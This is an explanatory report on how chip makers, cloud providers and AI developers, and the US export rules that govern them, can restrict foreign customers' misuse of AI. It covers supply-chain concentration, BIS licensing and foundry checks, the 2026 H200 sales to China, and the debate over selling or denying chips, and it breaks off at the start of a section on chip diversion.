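# How suppliers of chips, cloud computing and AI models can limit misuse by foreign customers

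## Why AI depends on a few suppliers and what they can withhold

A few companies hold most of the important positions in the supply chain for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To train a model, developers use computers to run an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it gives useful answers. Training and using a model both require computing power, known as compute. Few countries can produce the necessary chips, and few have a company that can train a frontier model. The rest buy chips abroad, rent computing power in a foreign company's data centre, or pay to use a model over the internet.

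That dependence gives suppliers and their governments a way to limit what foreign customers do. Supplier-side control is any limit on use that works through the company providing the chips, computing power or model, whether the company chose the limit or its government ordered it. Its advocates want it to prevent misuse, meaning the use of AI to cause serious harm. How well it can do this depends first on the product, because suppliers keep possession of some products while customers use them and hand others over permanently.

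### From lithography machine to hosted model

Making an AI chip, a processor built for training and running large models, starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Makers of the most advanced chips rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China compete with ASML in older deep-ultraviolet machines, as the news story *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* reported. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) mention arguments that chipmakers could manage without EUV, though with a significant loss of efficiency.

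ASML's customers include foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is by far the largest. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI processors, and Google and Amazon also design their own. Each processor shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it in constant use. Data centre owners then install the chips and provide the networking, cooling and electricity they need. An advanced model requires tens of thousands of chips.

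Developers come last in the AI supply chain. Leading developers include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer can keep a model's weights on servers it chooses and sell access over the internet (hosted access), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies.

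The market research firm Counterpoint Research tracks foundry revenue, and its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers memory. Voronoi, a data graphics site, ranked chip designers by the computing capacity they shipped, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The research organisation Epoch AI used the same unit to estimate who owns the chips.

| Step | Leading firms and home countries | Share | Period and source |
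|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole supplier | 2025, TechInsights |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 75%, 6%, 5% | Third quarter 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea), Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33%, 18% | Second quarter 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (United States), Huawei (China) | 65.5%, then about 22%, 5%, 5% and 3% | Fourth quarter 2025, calculated from Voronoi's unit counts |
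| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (United States) | 71% together | Fourth quarter 2025, Epoch AI |
| Model weights and hosted access | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (United States) | Five to ten companies at the frontier | 2024, Belfield |

The foundry figure probably understates TSMC's hold on AI chips, because it counts revenue from every kind of chip that foundries make. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of the contract market for finer manufacturing processes (10 nanometres and below) at about 90% in 2020. The overall figure looks solid, since TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% for the second quarter, close to Counterpoint's 73% for the same quarter.

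The data-centre figure measures ownership, so it can't be used to infer shares of the cloud-rental market. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If that is about right, a customer refused by all three developers would lose access to their models but could still look for computing power in many other places.

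### What a supplier can do after delivery

Suppliers can refuse a customer, set conditions, observe use and withdraw the product. The conditions can cover who may use the product, where and for what, and an export licence sometimes requires them. Before delivery, sellers of chips and sellers of hosted access are in much the same position because both can refuse the customer or insist on terms, but their positions differ greatly afterwards.

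Sastry and colleagues explain that whoever holds a chip controls the network connection through which users send it instructions, and can shut anyone out, if necessary by unplugging the chip. Selling the chip gives that control to the buyer. The chip keeps working even if the buyer breaks the contract, and the seller cannot reliably see what it computes. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that export controls assume that someone can verify who is using a chip, and for what, after it is sold, but do not themselves provide a way to do so. Engineers have proposed chips that meter their own calculations or stop working unless their authorisation is renewed, but Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development.

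After a sale, the chip seller can still refuse the next order. Belfield thinks this power matters a good deal because each generation of chips falls behind within years or even months, so a stockpile soon loses its value. The argument holds for a customer that wants to train frontier models, but it is much weaker for one that can do harm with older chips.

Rented chips stay in the provider's data center, so the provider can end a customer's access at any moment. For billing, it already records which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work drew. Ansari thinks these records could be used for monitoring today, but notes that each provider sees only its own machines. The records also show the size of a job more clearly than its purpose.

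Hosted access gives the supplier the most control. Every request goes to servers running the developer's model, so the developer can in principle inspect requests, block some of them, and close the account. If the servers belong to a separate cloud company, that company can independently shut off access.

Once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, whether the developer published them, a hacker stole them or an insider leaked them. The holder can easily duplicate the file and pass it on, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the copy problem and compare it with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A licence can still forbid certain uses of the weights, but the developer cannot see whether anyone obeys, and contract and copyright law work poorly across borders. A government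 that fears a cut-off therefore has a reason to prefer owning chips to renting them, and a downloaded model to a hosted one.

### Misuse by states and by non-state actors

State misuse occurs when a government's armed forces, police or intelligence services use AI for military operations, surveillance or cyber attacks. Criminal enterprises, terrorist groups and individuals are responsible for non-state misuse. A control can be strong against one kind of misuse and have almost no effect on the other.

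An army that buys foreign chips to train a specialised model for a weapon needs hardware and somewhere to put it. The chip supplier has one good opportunity to stop the army, before the sale, and even that may fail. Sastry and colleagues list specialised military AI among the uses that could pose major risks with only a small amount of compute, and controls aimed at large purchases would miss these uses.

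A small group that wants a frontier model's help in designing a novel pathogen may own no AI chips and so be unaffected by chip export rules. If it uses hosted access, the developer can see the request and refuse. If it runs a copy of the weights on its own or rented machines, the developer can do neither, and the group may use too few computers for anyone to notice. Sastry and colleagues add that the resulting designs could spread far beyond the place where the model ran, so the size of a deployment is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

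Chip controls mostly affect states and large companies, while controls on hosted models affect anyone who lacks a copy of equivalent weights. Sastry and colleagues warn that both criminal enterprises and hostile states could steal weights, and expect legal penalties to constrain these thieves less than they constrain ordinary users.

### Hubs that watch and hubs that exclude

Before there were controls on AI chips, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that a central position in a market gives a government coercive power. They describe the world economy as networks of connected nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges. New nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Services become more valuable as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster than firms at the edge. As a result, a few hubs carry most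 of the traffic, although the companies that built them wanted only efficiency and profit.

A state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can gather information from whatever passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe all the others. It can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

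Their leading example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions. It carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Governments have used it for both surveillance and exclusion. Lawfare recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used intelligence from SWIFT to target organisations that funded terrorist groups. In 2012 the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

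The argument assumes that the state has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and that its domestic institutions allow it to give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman use the internet as an example where the second condition held only in part. American agencies could make the large internet companies hand over information, but the United States had no institutions for making them cut other countries off. When hubs are in several jurisdictions, the states have to cooperate. This applies to AI chips, because the supply chain steps with the fewest suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States.

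The theory's fit with AI is less certain than its popularity in this debate suggests. Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet, and mentioned global supply chains only as an area with anecdotal evidence. They also exclude ordinary commodity trade, where there are many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Hosted models and rented compute resemble SWIFT quite closely, since every use passes through the supplier and leaves a trace there. A chip supplier handles the goods once and then sees no more of them. This looks more like bilateral dependence, in which one country needs a good from another and has no substitute supplier, and which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate and older source of power. On that reading, chip suppliers can cut customers off (the chokepoint effect) but can observe very little of what they do (the panopticon effect).

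Political scientists also disagree about how long lopsided networks last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected them to even out over time as other players filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman answer that hubs reinforce their own position in the short to medium term, but concede that networks may change in the longer run. Anyone planning a control that has to last a decade therefore cannot assume that today's hubs will remain dominant.

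*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term more broadly, as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. An "actor" could be a company that cuts off a customer on its own initiative.

### Why compute, and how long the advantage lasts

Sastry and colleagues start from the ingredients of a model instead of the structure of the market. A developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. They ask which of these a government could realistically govern, and find four properties that favour compute:

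- It is detectable. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a great deal of electricity. One estimate they cite put the number of data centres in the 100-megawatt class at only about 140 in 2023.
- It is excludable, because two users cannot run different work on the same computing capacity at once and the holder of a chip decides who gets it.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their operations per second, memory and connection speeds.
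- Its supply chain is concentrated, as the market shares above show.

They rate the other ingredients on the same four properties, and only compute scores high on all four. A trained model scores low on detectability and quantifiability, and medium on excludability. They conclude that rules on how people deploy models will not be enough alone, since a single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute and is hard to find. A government that can govern compute can better see who is building what, has some influence over who gets to build it, and has a way to enforce rules.

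All this assumes that dangerous capability requires a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues say this assumption could fail because better algorithms and chips reduce the compute needed for a given ability, small, narrow models can be dangerous, and the controls themselves give customers a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain. They also warn that careless compute governance could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Whoever possesses chips can exclude others from using them, so once the chips are in another country's data centre, the owner there has that power.

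Belfield, a co-author of that paper, compares the concentration of the AI supply chain with that of nuclear exports. The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, including "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and weapons applications. Each of these dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. Belfield places the critical companies in the United States and four of its allies or partners (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), so a small group of governments could run a non-proliferation regime for chips.

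The comparison is a good measure of how few parties have to agree on a refusal. But it makes AI supply look somewhat more concentrated than it is, because it sets the whole range of nuclear goods against the narrow steps of the chip chain. At the design step, five companies, including Huawei, shipped substantial capacity in late 2025. The comparison also leaves out what happens after export. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities in the buyer's country, and Belfield proposes an equivalent agency for AI because none exists. He also says the case weakens if more compute stops producing better models, if algorithms improve sharply, or if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

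Ansari thinks the period in which manufacturing is concentrated enough to make hardware controls practicable is already shortening. Foundry revenue does not show this so far. According to Counterpoint, TSMC's share rose from 71% in the second quarter of 2025 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, while China's SMIC stayed at about 5%, although revenue from all chips is a rough proxy for the ability to make AI chips. SK hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory fell from 64% to 50% in the year to mid-2026, but the gain went to Samsung, which is also South Korean. The shift that supports Ansari's view is in ordinary memory chips, where the Chinese manufacturer CXMT went from 4% of the world market to 10% over the same year.

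## Export rules on AI chips and the factories that make them

A chip seller has the best chance of stopping a customer before delivery, and American export law focuses on that stage. Anyone sending an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a rule on chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained that it controls these chips because advanced models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and speed up military planning, and because China was exporting surveillance technology. BIS said it aimed to keep the chips from malicious non-state actors as well as from states.

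### How BIS decides whether a sale needs a licence

The item, the destination, the end user or the end use can each create a licence requirement for an exporter. Whether the end user or end use does so depends heavily on what the exporter knows.

BIS controls chips by performance, so the exporter first classifies the item. The most powerful AI chips have the classification number 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. A chip below the performance thresholds is not covered by these entries, but the exporter still has to work through the other steps.

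BIS sorts destination countries into groups. In October 2022 it required licences for AI chips bound for China, and a year later it extended the requirement to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS added licence requirements for several more countries in November 2026.

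The end user can matter more than the destination. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations, and an exporter generally needs a licence to send them anything the export regulations cover. BIS also applies the chip controls to any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid these controls by buying through a European subsidiary. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, and that officials disagreed over whether there had ever been a loophole. BIS also wrote a rule to cover some affiliates of companies on the Entity List, but in November 2025 it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

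The end-use rules cover uses such as weapons, military intelligence and supercomputers, and can require a licence for a chip that would otherwise not need one. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, cited a report that the Chinese company Tencent had trained a model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The training probably needed more than 200 petaflops of computing power. A cluster of that size would meet the US definition of a supercomputer, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) explained.

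The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* noted that export law treats wilful avoidance of facts as knowledge, so an exporter cannot avoid these rules by declining to ask questions. BIS publishes "red flags", or signs that a buyer may not be what it claims. An exporter who notices one must investigate and, if the doubt remains, ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company. In September 2020 it told Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, that certain shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC needed a licence because of the risk of military use, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

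An export that needs a licence may still be allowed. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means it starts from refusal. Suppose a German dealer wants to sell Nvidia H100s, which fall under 3A090, to the Berlin office of a Chinese company. Germany is not in a restricted group, so the destination does not create a licence requirement. The dealer still needs a licence because the buyer's parent company is in China, and BIS will review the application under a presumption of denial.

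### Measuring a chip

BIS expresses a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP). The calculation uses the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and their bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, not counting a faster mode that skips zeros, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The news site TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, calculated that 12 million TPP is the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s. That works out to 16,000 per chip, which is nearly the same.

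AI chips commonly perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying the operations per second by the bit length gives both the same score, so a chip doesn't look faster merely because it is working on shorter numbers.

Nvidia developed the H20 after the US government stopped sales of more powerful chips to China in late 2023. Tom's Hardware put the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the H20's speed, depending on the number format. Dividing the H100's TPP of 15,800 by those ratios gives the H20 a TPP of about 2,400 to 4,800.

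TPP understates the H20's value as a substitute because it does not count memory. Answering users requires repeatedly fetching a model's weights from memory, so a chip with modest computing power and fast memory can do this work well. Moolenaar complained that the H20 far outperformed anything Chinese companies could make, especially in high-bandwidth memory. For a time the US government banned the H20 too, but it lifted the ban in July 2025. When BIS set a new ceiling for sales to China in January 2026, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

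### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS uses it to claim authority over a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes for a Chinese designer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

Suppose a Chinese company sends its design for an AI chip to TSMC, which makes the chip in a plant that relies on American machines. If a major component of the plant is the product of controlled American technology, the chip counts as a direct product of that technology, and US export law applies to it. If the chip also exceeds the performance threshold, TSMC needs a licence from BIS to ship it to China, just as Nvidia would need one to ship a chip from California.

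Another version of the rule depends on who the customer is. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List with a "footnote 4" designation. Foundries then needed a licence to send these companies the chips they had ordered, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explained.

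The US can enforce the rule against large foreign companies, but violations may continue for years first. Between September 2020 and September 2024, the German company Bosch sold miniature motion and pressure sensors (MEMS) and related software for mobile phones to Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (Evertiq, 2026) reported that Bosch shipped about $72 million of goods without a licence and agreed to a $36 million penalty. Bosch had reported itself to BIS, and self-reporting usually reduces a penalty.

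The rule works for AI chips because, in BIS's judgement, chips above the thresholds are extremely hard to make without American technology, software and tools. The rule would not apply to a foundry that managed without them.

### Machines and memory

A country that cannot buy AI chips may try to make its own. The October 2022 rules therefore covered chip-making equipment as well as chips and supercomputers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security went further with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The new rule controlled more kinds of equipment, created new foreign direct product rules to hinder advanced chip production, and controlled certain high-bandwidth memory for the first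 time. Most of that memory comes from South Korean companies, so a control limited to American-made goods would achieve little.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a BIS exception that permits limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions. It also reports eight new red flags to help exporters detect risky transactions.

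The largest equipment case so far depended on the machines' country of origin. Applied Materials sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them before sending them to SMIC. The company apparently reasoned that this work made them Korean goods. BIS disagreed and found that the company had committed 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, involving about $126 million of equipment. In February 2026, it fined the company about $252 million and imposed a three-year export ban, which is suspended as long as the company pays the fine and completes its audits. The ban is arguably a greater threat than the fine because the company depends on exports.

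Mondaq adds that the company's internal messages showed concern about losing SMIC's business to competitors. Such competition creates much of the need for allied rules, because if only the United States blocks the sale of a machine, a foreign manufacturer can sell its own.

The Netherlands alone can keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from a buyer, because ASML is the only company that makes them. For older deep-ultraviolet machines, the Netherlands and Japan would both have to refuse, and China would still have its own manufacturer. The US foreign direct product rule lets Washington claim jurisdiction over some of these machines because American technology is used to make them. Dutch and Japanese export laws apply directly to the manufacturers, and the two governments can inspect them and punish violations at home.

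Chip-making machines also need spare parts and maintenance for years after delivery. Their makers therefore have more influence after a sale than chip sellers do, because withdrawing service can disrupt a production line. Members of Congress want allied governments to use that influence. The proposed MATCH Act would press them to stop their companies from servicing Chinese chip-making tools, according to The Business Times. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that equipment controls were crucial to keeping the American lead over China (*Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, The Korea Times, 2026).

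### What a foundry cannot see

The foreign direct product rule makes a foundry responsible for chips that somebody else designed. A foundry such as TSMC can see the pattern it prints on silicon, but it may not know how fast the finished product will run or who will use it. A dishonest customer can understate the chip's performance or order through a company that conceals the real buyer.

BIS first tried to help foundries with a red flag. From October 2023, it treated a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a strong sign that the foundry needed a licence. Transistors are the switches that do a chip's calculations, and a foundry can count them without relying on its customer's claims.

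By January 2025 BIS had found that this was not enough, because some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the performance threshold. A customer could also order a piece of silicon just below the limit and have a packaging company combine it with others into a much more powerful product. Packaging companies, or OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), turn the foundry's silicon into finished chips. Even if a foundry did its own packaging, its contract might bar it from examining the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway.

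BIS wrote that the danger was "not hypothetical" because it had seen persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In December 2025, Moolenaar alleged that Huawei's recent gains in chip performance came from a chip it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. If he is right, failures of foundry and memory controls partly explain Huawei's apparent progress, which matters for the later argument over whether denying access to chips works.

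The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, and the foundry or packaging company needs a licence to send it anywhere in the world unless it can overcome that presumption. It can do so in three ways:

- The designer is "approved". BIS has examined the company's application and put it on a published list of designers it trusts to report performance accurately.
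- The packaging company is approved and can confirm what the finished chip contains.
- The designer is "authorized". It has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of the countries BIS regards as lower risk (groups A:1 and A:5), has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry then reports to BIS.

Authorized status was meant to be an interim step toward approval. From 13 April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approval, and its authorized status would have ended 180 days after it applied. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed that date to 31 December.

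The presumption makes the decision depend on evidence that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can establish the number of transistors with the packaging company. But the scheme uses a designer's country to judge its honesty, which can hurt legitimate companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warned that Israeli designers could not qualify as authorized under the November 2026 version and would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explained that in the same rule BIS narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

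### Four years of changing rules

Each change answered a way around the previous rule, a change of government or a new view of the China trade. The main steps since 2022 were these:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips going to China and controls chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | BIS lowers the room for slightly weaker chips, covers more countries and adds checks for foundries |
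| December 2024 | BIS controls more equipment and some high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | BIS tightens foundry checks and issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS allows case-by-case review of some chips for China |
| November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and controls foreign data centres that serve restricted-country companies |

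In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adjusted the thresholds because it had learned that some chips just outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the purpose as restricting technology that China could use to modernise its military.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in office, was much more ambitious. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk buyers and easier routes for trusted ones. It also controlled some model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) gave 15 May 2025 as the deadline for exporters to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied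 governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The replacement took eighteen months. The rule stayed on the books in the meantime, and companies could not be sure which parts still described the law, because some only repeated older BIS guidance. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticized the government for abandoning the rule before it had a replacement.

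In November 2026 BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and its special exceptions but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. An AI chip made in Taiwan with American tools is therefore still under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, even though exports to many destinations no longer need a licence. BIS described the new rule in its announcement as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) took that wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

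### The January 2026 opening to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is the predecessor of Nvidia's current flagship chips and has about the same TPP as the H100. BIS put the policy into law with a rule on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall below these limits.

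To qualify, the exporter has to certify or show that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their chips because of the sale, and the chips for China will not take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
- The chips are not for a military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons user or purpose, and no such user will have remote access to them.
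- The buyer has know-your-customer checks to keep out prohibited users, and has disclosed any cloud customers from eight listed places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- The place where the chips will go has physical security.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment and confirmed the chips' performance.

BIS described the cap as a share of total product shipped, but the regulation measures it in aggregate TPP. For a single product the two measures are equivalent, because every unit has the same TPP. US shipments are counted from when the product first went on sale there, so the permitted number grows with cumulative US sales. If a company had sold two million units in the United States, it could sell one million to China. The cap keeps China's supply of a given chip below America's, but it is not based on how much computing power would be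 dangerous in Chinese hands.

Testing in the United States guards against the sale of a more powerful chip than the licence describes. The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so chips from a Taiwanese foundry have to pass through the United States first. Shipments sent directly to China from another country still face a presumption of denial.

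The ban on military use is the condition most relevant to state misuse and the hardest to check. It depends on the exporter's certificate and the buyer's promises about its customers. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certificates by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But the laboratory tests the chip before export, and nobody outside the buyer's data centre can reliably see what it computes afterwards. Cloud companies in China that rent out the chips must also refuse them to military users and may not pass on models trained on the chips to customers they have not disclosed, but these companies answer first to the Chinese government.

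### How many chips BIS approved

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish figures on applications to export AI chips to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million they had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

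If each approved chip counts as about one H100, the approvals amount to roughly 5.5% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The share would be somewhat higher if many of the approved chips were AMD's, since the ceiling allows a chip about a third more powerful than the H100.

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Together these make up 31% of the 879,000 chips approved, and all four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. The former US official Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported. Commerce answered that its licensing followed the January rule and its added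 security requirements. It evidently does not treat a Pentagon listing as proof that a company is a military end user, so Commerce and the Pentagon are applying different tests to the same buyers.

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. About ten companies had permission to buy the H200 by May, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for BIS, told Congress that exports had begun but were "minimal", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to* (2026). Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, and in November it announced that it was no longer shipping the chip to China.

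The 879,000 figure is therefore good evidence of what the US government was willing to allow, but poor evidence of how much computing power China gained.

### Selling weaker chips or refusing them

Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should be allowed to compete in China within national security limits. He reasons that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers, above all Huawei, a home market without their strongest competitor, and that they can use the revenue to improve their products and then sell them abroad. If Chinese developers buy from Nvidia instead, they continue to depend on American technology, and Washington keeps its influence over them. Nvidia would also make a lot of money, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

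Nvidia's software gives this argument some support. Chinese companies prefer its programming platform, CUDA, to anything available at home, and Tom's Hardware named this as one reason the H20 succeeded in China. Developers who have written programs for one company's chips have a reason to stay with that company.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not think China will become dependent on American chips. He wrote in January 2026 that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it, that this will take many years, and that American chips would only strengthen Chinese AI in the meantime. Moolenaar adds that total computing power drives progress in AI more than the efficiency of each chip does, so using many second-best chips can make up for the weakness of each one. The Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren objected to the H200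 decision as part of a pattern. In a letter published by Meeks's office in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under*, they noted that a month earlier the administration had approved about $1 billion of AI chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia despite those countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 disputed the idea that China would soon overtake the United States, but all warned about giving it wider access to advanced chips. Their case for denying China the chips rests partly on protecting the US lead.

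The two camps disagree mainly about how far Huawei's progress depends on American policy. If Huawei gets its customers because US export rules keep Nvidia out of China, selling Nvidia's chips there could slow Huawei down. But the Chinese government restricted H200 purchases after Washington had approved them, which suggests that Beijing will protect its chipmakers' market itself. This weakens Huang's argument considerably. The restrictions also mean that the sales have so far given China little of the boost Amodei fears, though that could change quickly if Beijing decided it needed the chips.

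In July 2025, Moolenaar proposed a middle course: replacing fixed limits with a moving standard that would keep American exports just ahead of the best chip China can make in quantity. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, while Chinese buyers would gain little that they could not get at home. The January 2026 ceiling departs from this idea by allowing a chip with several times the computing power of the H20, which Moolenaar already considered better than anything Chinese companies could produce. A moving standard would require reliable information about Chinese factories, and buyers could raise the limit by passing off a smuggled foreign chip as Chinese-made.

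The case for denying chips to prevent misuse is strongest where the harm requires training a frontier model. It is weaker for small, specialised military systems, because a few thousand H200s, or chips the Chinese armed forces already have, could be ample for those. A cap based on American sales does little to prevent such uses, and which buyers are approved matters more than the total number of chips sold.

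The proposed AI Overwatch Act would treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China, according to The Business Times. Under current law, BIS can switch from presuming it will refuse licences to reviewing applications case by case without prior notice or public comment, as it did in January 2026, and a later administration can reverse the change just as quickly.

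## How controlled chips are smuggled and diverted

Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold item to a user or place that the authorities did not approve. With AI chips, it usually starts when a manufacturer sells them to a buyer that US rules allow, or appear to allow. The chips then reach China after one or more resales.

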